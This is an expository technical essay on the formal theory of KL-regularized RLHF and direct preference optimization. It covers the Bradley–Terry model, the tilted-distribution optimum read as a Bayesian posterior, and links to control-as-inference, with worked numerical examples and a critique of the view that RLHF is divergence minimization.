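# Formal interpretations of KL-regularized RLHF and direct preference optimization

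## What are KL-regularized RLHF and direct preference optimization?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adapting a language model to what people want. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Most of these methods also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its starting version. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the term "KL-regularized". Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses the same kind of comparisons and starts from the same objective, but doesn't use a separate scoring network or reinforcement learning.

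### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for a prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and π is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. This is one of the simplest reinforcement learning settings, since each episode has only one prompt, one response, and one score.

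Before RLHF or DPO, developers train the model to predict the next token of a large body of text, mostly from the web. To turn it into an assistant, they usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and further training raises the probability of those responses. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) points out that it is hard to collect enough of these demonstrations, and that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. RLHF and DPO take advantage of this by training on such comparisons.

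Developers keep a frozen copy of the supervised model as the reference policy, π_ref, and later penalize the model being trained for moving away from that copy. Other set-ups use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference policy.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers rate responses from 1 to 10 in an early version. Even good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed, so the team asked them to compare four responses and pick the best instead.

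To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The score difference is the log odds of the preference. The level of the scores has no meaning, because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

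A reward model is a network fitted to produce such scores. Developers usually take the supervised language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize

loss(r) = − E[ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over the comparison data. This is the ordinary loss of a two-way classifier. If the network puts the preferred response two points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if it puts it two points behind, the pair adds 2.13.

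Labelers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that its trained labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, if all pairs were equally hard and labelers judged independently, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6 points between the two responses' scores. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the scale. Bradley–Terry also assumes that labelers share one score for each response and disagree only by chance, which is a substantive claim about people. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry a standard assumption of the field.

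### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of the log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under P:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms,

KL(π || π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

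The unit is the nat. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, but it is not a true distance because it is not symmetric. Practitioners still often call it "KL distance", as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

RLHF uses reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's responses. If the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.5 and training cuts that to 0.001, the divergence is 0.69. If the reference gives B 0.001 and training raises that to 0.5, the divergence is 2.76. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the trained policy stops producing a response that the reference often produced, and large when it often produces one that the reference almost never did.

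Engineers estimate the divergence from samples because no one can sum over all possible texts. They have the model in training write many responses, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences.

### The objective

With these pieces the goal of KL-regularized RLHF fits on one line. Find the policy π that

maximizes E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ),

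where prompts come from a dataset, responses come from π, and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. In practice the algorithm works with an adjusted reward for each response, r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), whose average is the same expression.

When A has reward 1 and B has reward 0 in the earlier two-response example, and β = 0.5, the reference policy scores 0.5. Always producing A gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, or 0.65. The 90–10 policy scores 0.72, close to the best possible policy, which produces A about 88% of the time. With β = 5, the best policy stays close to the reference and produces A 55% of the time, while with β = 0.1 it almost always produces A. The exact formula for the best policy reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β).

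Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for penalizing divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style of a passage and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty on an automatic score for positive sentiment, one continuation read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

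A bug in the same project showed the separate effects of the two terms. A code change flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty in a way that trained the model to produce text that would get low ratings, while still keeping it close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, in readable prose, whatever the opening passage.

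How far a policy drifts from the reference is hard to predict from β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task. At 10 nats, a response from the trained policy is on (geometric) average about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. This is a moderate shift for a whole passage of text, because small changes at each token multiply.

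### The two pipelines

InstructGPT illustrates the standard RLHF pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and hired about 40 contractors.

1. Labelers wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on all the pairs that each ranking implies. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. When the team shuffled these into one pile, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.
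3. The team optimized the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A KL penalty at each token tied the policy to the supervised model.

The last step needs reinforcement learning because text is discrete, and one cannot differentiate the reward through the choice of a token. Instead, the algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. This takes a lot of computation because the policy generates text throughout training, while the reference policy, the reward model and a value network (which predicts the expected reward) also have to run.

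DPO uses the same kind of preference data as RLHF, but it has no separate reward model and doesn't sample from the policy during training. In its basic form, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy and ask people which is better. They then train the policy on those pairs with a single classification loss, which is the reward-model loss above with β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in place of r(x,y). If the comparisons come from another model, as with a public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting a reference policy to the preferred responses, so that it roughly matches the source of the data.

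The paper that introduced DPO tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. These models were small by later standards, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones. DPO's savings in memory and computation are less disputed. Its main drawback, according to Murphy, is that it can learn only from preference data. The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF can use any score, such as whether a program passes its tests.

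### Priors, and where the penalty came from

Bayes' rule is a way to revise a belief using evidence. The initial belief, called the prior, gives each possibility a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true. The products, rescaled to sum to one, form the revised belief, called the posterior.

This vocabulary entered the subject early. KL control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s, studies agents that maximize a reward while staying close to a "prior policy". In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this idea to networks that generate sequences. They trained one network to predict the next note in melodies, froze a copy of it as the prior policy, and trained another to earn rewards for following rules of music theory. Multiplying their objective, E[r]/c − KL, by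 c gives the objective above, with c in place of β.

They combined a reward with a penalty because a hand-written reward cannot capture what makes a melody good, and a network trained on data alone produces tunes that lack structure. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network. When the team applied the method to chemical formulas written as text, it also produced a higher share of valid molecules.

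Ziegler and colleagues credited Jaques and her co-authors for the penalty and replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgments. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred their model's continuations to those of the original 86% of the time. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The training had worked as designed, but the learned reward was a poor measure of a summary's quality. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

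InstructGPT extended RLHF from narrow tasks to following general instructions. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly. DPO was published a year later.

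Both methods are still in use. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, while many alternatives have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared by the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers PPO with a KL penalty, DPO, and several methods derived from DPO. The source of the reward has changed more than the penalty, since developers now also use judgments from other language models and automatic checks of mathematics and code.

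In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the formula for the best policy in KL-regularized RLHF to see how far their training fell short of the optimum. DPO rests on the same formula, which multiplies the reference policy by a function of the reward and rescales the result, just as Bayes' rule updates a prior. Another body of theory starts with assistance games, in which a machine does not know what a person wants and has to find out while it acts. What can one prove about RLHF and DPO, and how do those results compare with the theory of assistance games?

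## Why is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective a Bayesian posterior?

For each prompt x, exactly one policy scores highest on the KL-penalized objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The optimal policy is the tilted distribution, also known as a Gibbs distribution. The partition function Z(x) is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and Z(x) as the overall probability of the evidence. One can derive it from the objective in a few lines of algebra, or start from a probability model and derive the same objective.

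### The derivation

If the policy can be any distribution for each prompt, one can solve the problem one prompt at a time. Leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

This is almost a KL divergence, but the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) add up to Z instead of one. By the definition of π*, each of them equals Z π*(y). Substituting that and taking Z out of the logarithm gives

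J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The policy π now appears only in the last term. KL divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over y drawn from π gives −KL(π || π*) ≤ Σ ( π*(y) − π(y) ) ≤ 0, with equality only if π = π*. The highest possible score is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same identity and shows that maximizing the penalized reward over any set of policies is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(π || π*), over that set. If a network can represent only some policies, the best of them is therefore the one with the smallest KL(π || π*).

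A more common proof uses calculus. *EXACT* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative for each response to zero. At the optimum, r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), the adjusted reward that the training algorithm works with, must therefore have the same value, β log Z, for every response. Because the values are equal, moving a little probability from one response to another does not increase the objective.

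The result has three conditions:

- β must be above zero. At β = 0 the objective is the plain expected reward, and if several responses tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them is optimal.
- Z must be finite. It always is when the reward has an upper bound. For a counterexample, take a reference policy that ends its text with probability one half at each token, and let the reward be the number of tokens. Z is then infinite for any β up to about 1.44, and there is no best policy because longer text always pays. A cap on length removes the problem.
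- The search must range over all distributions. A real network covers only some of them, and training may not find the best of those.

The optimum also gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy never produces, because giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. Likewise, in Bayesian updating, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

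### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and that the reference policy favors the worst of them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| exp(r/β) at β = 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 |
| Reference × exp(r/β) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
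| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |

At β = 1 the products add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing them by Z gives the optimum. Its expected reward is 1.350 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.323. The objective is the difference, 1.027, which equals log Z and so matches the identity. The reference policy scores 0.7 on the same objective, and a policy that always produces C scores 0.391. Each falls short of 1.027 by its KL divergence from the optimum (0.327 and 0.637).

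B becomes slightly less likely even though its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. A response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z, which is 1.027 here.

With β = 0.5, the optimum puts 80% of its probability on C. The expected reward rises to 1.764, the divergence to 0.915, and the value of the objective to 1.306. That value approaches the highest reward, 2, as β shrinks toward zero, and the reference policy's average reward, 0.7, as β grows. Control theorists therefore describe β log Z as a soft maximum.

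When several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative odds under the reference policy as β approaches zero. Dymetman considers a checker that gives each response a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. In this limit, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on validity, which discards the invalid responses and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones to sum to 1. In his example, the reference policy gives three valid responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the other half goes to invalid ones. The limiting probabilities of the valid responses are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

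### The optimality variable

The algebra shows that the optimum looks like a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go the other way and derive the objective from a problem of inference. They introduce a binary variable O, the optimality variable, whose chance of being 1 depends on the reward:

P(O=1 | y) = exp( r(y)/β ).

With the reference policy as the prior over responses, Bayes' rule gives

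P(y | O=1) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / P(O=1), where P(O=1) = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) = Z.

This distribution is again π*. We can sample from it by drawing a response from the reference policy, keeping it with probability exp(r/β), and otherwise drawing again.

The variable has a plain meaning in an example from Korbak and colleagues, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, Z is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive, and the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Most learned rewards don't have such an interpretation, which leads to objections to the Bayesian account as a whole.

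A probability can't exceed one, so this derivation needs rewards that are zero or negative. In the three-response example, C would have a "probability" of 7.39. Subtracting a constant c at least as large as the highest reward from every reward fixes this. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) includes this subtraction in its definition, exp((r − c)/τ), where c is the maximum reward and τ corresponds to β. With c = 2, the rewards in the example become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of keeping A, B and C are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. On average, 1,000 draws from the reference policy yield about 68 A's, 110 B's and 200 C's that are kept. C makes up 200 of these 378, or 0.529, as before.

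The shift has no effect on the posterior because it multiplies every likelihood and Z by exp(−c/β). This holds even if c differs between prompts, as it can in a reward model trained on comparisons. The shift does change P(O=1), which is 0.378 with c = 2 and 0.139 with c = 3, so the size of P(O=1) alone has no meaning.

The shift isn't necessary. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that an undirected graphical model can use exp(r) directly as a weight. Such a model normalizes its weights at the end, so they have to be nonnegative but don't have to be probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and describes the result as a generalized Bayes update. The term fits rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks equally well.

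### The evidence lower bound

Bayes' rule explains where π* comes from. To see why someone looking for it would maximize reward minus a KL penalty, start with the log-probability of the evidence, multiply and divide by an arbitrary policy π inside the sum, and then move the logarithm inside the average:

log P(O=1) = log Σ π(y) · [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) log[ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

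= E[r]/β − KL(π || π_ref) = J(π)/β.

The inequality is Jensen's. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Statisticians call this bound the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and use it in variational inference. When a posterior is too hard to compute, variational inference approximates it by searching a family of distributions for the one with the highest ELBO. Since J(π)/β is an ELBO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes J is doing variational inference, with the language model as the approximating family.

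By the identity above, the gap between log P(O=1) and its lower bound is KL(π || π*), so the bound is exact only for π*. In the example with rewards shifted by 2, log P(O=1) is −0.973. The reference policy's bound is its average shifted reward, −1.3, because its KL penalty is zero. The gap is therefore 0.327, the same shortfall as before.

The objective equals −β KL(π || π*) + β log Z. Since neither β nor β log Z depends on π, the objective ranks policies in the same order as −KL(π || π*) and has the same optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues call the two "proportional", by which they mean equal up to scale and an additive constant. If they were strictly proportional, the objective would be zero at the optimum, where the divergence is zero, but in the example it is 1.027.

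### Origins in control theory

Dymetman traces the KL-penalized objective to work on linearly solvable control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Jaques and colleagues took the penalty they used for melody generation from the same field.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies an agent that moves between states and incurs a cost in each. The agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. Its total cost also includes the KL divergence between those probabilities and the "passive dynamics", which describe how the system moves without control. In the paper's simplest example, the system is a fair coin, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The optimal probability of heads is 0.5e^(−1) / (0.5e^(−1) + 0.5), or 0.27. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and rewards of −1 for heads and 0 for tails. Forcing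 tails every time would avoid the cost of heads, but it would increase the KL cost by more than it would save.

For problems with many steps, Todorov defined the desirability of a state as z = exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected total cost from that state on. The optimal probability of moving to a state is its passive probability times its desirability, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. He proved this with the same argument from the nonnegativity of KL divergence. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors, usually involves a search for the best action, but it becomes linear when written in terms of z. This linearity gives the field its name. Todorov used the method to approximate shortest paths in a network of 190,914 internet routers and found it about five times as fast as dynamic programming.

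The same reasoning shows what the posterior does at each token. The state is the text so far, and its desirability is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. The optimal policy picks each token with probability

π*(token | text) = π_ref(token | text) · z(text + token) / z(text).

Suppose response A in the example begins with "No", and B and C begin with "Yes". The reference policy starts with each word half the time. At β = 1, the desirability is 1 after "No" and 4.587 after "Yes", so the optimal policy starts with "Yes" 82% of the time. After "Yes", it continues to C 64% of the time. Multiplying these two probabilities before rounding gives the 0.53 in the table. For a real model, z is an average over too many completions to compute exactly.

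Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) applied the argument to whole trajectories in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. They wrote the total cost as a single KL divergence between the distribution of controlled trajectories and the distribution of uncontrolled ones weighted by exp(−cost). Its minimum is −log Z, where Z is the weighted distribution's normalizing constant, and the optimal control is the weighted distribution after normalization. In one test, a planner had to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The solution was equally likely to move the first block left or right, because both routes work equally well. A language model's response is a trajectory of tokens, so the result applies directly.

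Researchers had also replaced rewards with random variables before. *What is value* credits early versions to Cooper and Shachter, who turned maximizing reward into maximizing the likelihood of desired observations. Levine's tutorial brought this work together under the name "control as inference". It adds an optimality variable at every time step and infers the actions given that all these variables equal 1. Levine uses a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality, because any other prior can be folded into the reward. For RLHF, this means that a uniform prior with reward r + β log π_ref gives the same posterior as the prior π_ref with reward r, so the mathematics determines the product of prior and likelihood but not how to divide it between them.

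Levine also identified a case in which exact inference leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of −1 or a coin flip that pays 0 or −10, for an average of −5. Exact inference at β = 1 compares the average of exp(r), which is 0.368 for the sure reward and 0.500 for the flip, so it favors the flip. Conditioning on success also changes the coin's inferred odds, as if the agent could influence how it lands. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary, which turns exact inference into variational inference.

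This problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single response, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It could arise in a conversation, where the person's next message is uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the control-as-inference approach as "computation, not statistical inference", a distinction that matters for interpreting the RLHF posterior.

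### Combining rewards

Developers often want more than one thing from a response, such as helpfulness and safety, and add up several rewards. Since

exp( (r₁ + r₂)/β ) = exp( r₁/β ) · exp( r₂/β ),

adding rewards multiplies likelihoods, which is also how Bayes' rule treats independent pieces of evidence. One can update on r₁ first and then use the result as the prior for r₂. In the example at β = 1, let a second reward be −2 for C and 0 for A and B. Updating the optimum (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) on it gives 0.330, 0.538 and 0.132. A single update on the summed rewards 0, 1 and 0 gives the same numbers.

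At the optimum, two rounds of training with rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy as one round with reward r₁ + r₂, provided that every round uses the same β and the second round uses the first round's result as its reference policy. If the second round used the original reference policy instead, r₁ would not affect the final policy. Updating twice on the same reward at β = 1 gives the optimum for β = 0.5, so halving β is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

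Adding the likelihoods instead of the rewards produces a mixture of the optimal policies. Todorov showed in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* that if the desirability for a new problem is a weighted sum of the desirabilities for old ones, the new optimal policy is a mixture of the old optimal policies. Under a sum of rewards, a very low score on one reward can cancel a good score on another, whereas under a sum of likelihoods, a response does well if it scores high on either reward.

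Priors also combine by multiplication. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the optimal policy when the objective includes a weighted penalty for divergence from each of several reference models. The optimum has the same form as with one reference model, except that the prior is now the normalized product of the reference models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A response therefore has zero probability under the optimal policy if any reference model gives it zero probability.

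The Bayesian interpretation depends on the direction of the KL penalty. The same paper shows that with a forward penalty, KL(π_ref || π), which averages under the reference policy, the optimal probability is β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where c makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three responses at β = 1, this gives about 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The factor that multiplies the reference probability is no longer a fixed function of the reward, because c depends on the reference policy and on the rewards of all the other responses. Adding rewards also no longer multiplies their factors, so one cannot treat each reward as a separate piece of evidence.

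## What is that posterior about, and is inference a better description than reinforcement learning?

The tilted distribution π* is a posterior over responses to one prompt. Researchers also describe distributions over whole policies and over reward functions in Bayesian terms, but standard RLHF doesn't compute all of these.

| What is unknown | Prior | Data | What standard RLHF does |
|---|---|---|---|
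| The response to a prompt | The reference policy | The event O = 1, with likelihood exp(r/β) | Approximates the posterior |
| The policy | A distribution that favors policies close to the reference | Human comparisons | Doesn't use this posterior |
| The reward function | A distribution over reward functions | Human comparisons | Finds one best-fitting function |

### Responses, policies and reward functions

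The spread of a posterior over responses measures how varied the model's answers should be, not how sure anyone is about what people want. Suppose that labelers compare responses A and B four times and prefer A three times. A reward model fitted to this pair alone scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.10. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy produces A 75% of the time. The reward gap and the policy would be the same if labelers had preferred A in 3,000 of 4,000 comparisons.

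Yet we would know much more in the second case. If we start by treating every rate of preference for A as equally likely, four comparisons leave a 19% probability that most people prefer B. After 4,000 comparisons, that probability is practically zero. Changing β, however, changes the policy a great deal. At β = 0.1, the policy produces A more than 99.99% of the time, even if the reward comes from only four comparisons.

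Korbak and colleagues describe O = 1, the event the posterior conditions on, as the language model being optimal. This is slightly imprecise, because their formula gives O a probability for each response, and Bayes' rule yields π* only if O is about the response.

In a posterior over policies, each hypothesis is a whole language model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, use this idea to justify a version of DPO. They train a strong model on successful and failed attempts by a weaker model at tasks such as online shopping. The prior probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−β KL(π || π_ref)), with the weaker model as the reference, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry probability of the comparisons. The policy with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, minimizes

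−Σ log σ(score of better attempt − score of worse attempt) + β KL(π || π_ref),

where the scores come from the policy itself.

The standard DPO loss has no separate KL term, so this argument justifies a different loss. The weight on the prior is also a problem. A log posterior sums the log-likelihoods of the N comparisons, so dividing it by N leaves a weight of β/N on the KL term, and the prior matters less as data accumulates. Ye and colleagues average over the comparisons but keep the weight at β, which amounts to using a prior that becomes stronger with every new comparison.

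In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the prior on rewards instead. They classify reward-model training and standard DPO as maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed comparisons most probable and uses no prior. Their prior comes from an existing reward model's scores. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with the losing response's implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), multiplied by the gap between the two responses' scores, which lies between 0 and 1.

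In one MaPPO example, two correct answers to an arithmetic problem score 0.95 and 0.91, so the factor is only 0.04. DPO training cut the log-probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO training raised it to −10.4. The factor depends on which response won, so strictly speaking it isn't prior to the data, though MaPPO's change to DPO may well be useful. Like Ye and colleagues' method, MaPPO ends with a single estimate and discards the rest of the posterior.

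A posterior over reward functions would assign a probability to each reward function that could explain the comparisons. Standard RLHF instead fits one network by maximum likelihood, then trains the policy as if that network's scores were correct. Using a posterior wouldn't always change the result. The KL-penalized objective is linear in the reward, so the policy that maximizes its average over the posterior is the tilted distribution for the average reward. The uncertainty matters more when a system can ask a question or abstain, and some methods keep a posterior over rewards for that purpose.

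### What exp(r/β) measures

In statistics, a likelihood is a claim about how data arise. The Bradley–Terry model is such a claim because it predicts how often people will choose each response, and their choices can prove it wrong. The formula P(O=1 | y) = exp(r/β) is a stipulation, since nobody observes O and no data could show that another formula is more accurate. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard approach and mention alternatives.

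For comparison, we can condition on an event that people could observe, such as a labeler preferring the response to a separate one with a reward of 0. In the earlier example, where the three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the Bradley–Terry likelihood of this event is σ(r), which gives 0.5, 0.731 and 0.881. The posterior probabilities are then 0.387, 0.340 and 0.273. C's probability is therefore about half the 0.529 it had with exp(r).

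When the event is observable, there is also no β to choose. In RLHF, developers set β according to how far they want the policy to move. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to do this. At each update, it compared the measured divergence with a target, limited the relative error to 20% in either direction, and adjusted β by a tenth of that error, so by at most 2%. Later recipes mostly use a small constant, such as 0.05 in one public codebase, or no penalty. A statistician who decided in advance how far a belief should move, and rescaled the likelihood to move it that far, would not be learning from data in the usual sense.

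There is an exception when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, as in the inoffensive text example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends asking people how likely a response is to have some property and using the log of their answer as the reward. A response judged 90% likely to have the property then gets a likelihood of 0.9 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it gets 0.81, which counts the same judgment twice, so only β = 1 has the intended meaning here.

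Korbak and colleagues call exp(r/β) the "evidence" that the reward function provides. This term is the likelihood, while "evidence" usually means either the data or, as in "evidence lower bound", the data's overall probability. With most learned rewards, the only real observations are the labelers' comparisons, which influence π* through r. The name makes exp(r/β) sound more like a finding than it is, because the term combines a reward estimated from data with a weight, set by β, that the developer chose.

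### Does the divergence explain why RLHF works?

Korbak and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning (RL) is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They first argue that without a KL penalty, the best policy collapses to producing only the highest-scoring response, such as C in the three-response example. This would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, so collapse is a separate problem from bad rewards and poor search. They cite translation, summarization, story writing and code generation as tasks where models trained to maximize reward lost fluency and variety.

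This premise is weaker when several texts tie for the highest reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for every text that mentions Paris and 0 for every other text. The reference model conditioned on mentioning Paris already has the highest possible expected reward, and it keeps all the variety of the reference model's texts about Paris. If training produces a model that repeats a single sentence mentioning Paris, the cause is the training algorithm, since both models score 1.

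Collapse also may not always be bad. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze wants the best answer every time. If variety matters, developers can put it in the reward, for example by rewarding a response for solving a problem that earlier attempts failed to solve. Staying close to web text seems an indirect way to get varied responses. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for wanting only the best output in translation and summarization. They still see benefits in a full distribution, because its probabilities can measure the model's uncertainty and methods that draw on many samples often do better than picking the single most probable output.

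I find the fallibility of reward models a stronger reason for the penalty than the value of variety.

Human-written text contains knowledge and judgment that a reward model misses, and scoring is easier when the reward model only has to handle similar text. This argument treats the reference policy as information, which is what a prior should be. But the KL penalty also makes sense in RL terms, both for the reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave and because a varied policy keeps exploring.

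The other premise is that minimizing a divergence works without RL. Korbak and colleagues' example is a 2021 method called generative distributional control (GDC). Developers define a target distribution and train the model to minimize the forward divergence, KL(target || π), which averages over the target's responses. RL maximizes an average over the policy's own responses, so GDC isn't equivalent to RL. Korbak and colleagues say GDC's results are comparable to those of KL-regularized RL. Ordinary supervised training also minimizes a forward divergence, with the training data as the target.

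They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, and that calling it RL is only a redescription that is correct for one particular reward. The premises don't quite establish this. GDC's target already includes the preferences, and minimizing the divergence from the reference policy alone would leave the model unchanged. Both GDC and RLHF use a target that combines preferences with a starting model. The KL-penalized objective and −KL(π || π*) also rank all policies in the same order, so no result of KL-regularized RLHF can show that one of them, rather than the other, explains its success.

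Recent practice also counts against a simple version of the claim. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. When his team trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe. These examples show that RL without an explicit penalty can produce useful models, but they don't refute the theorem about the optimum.

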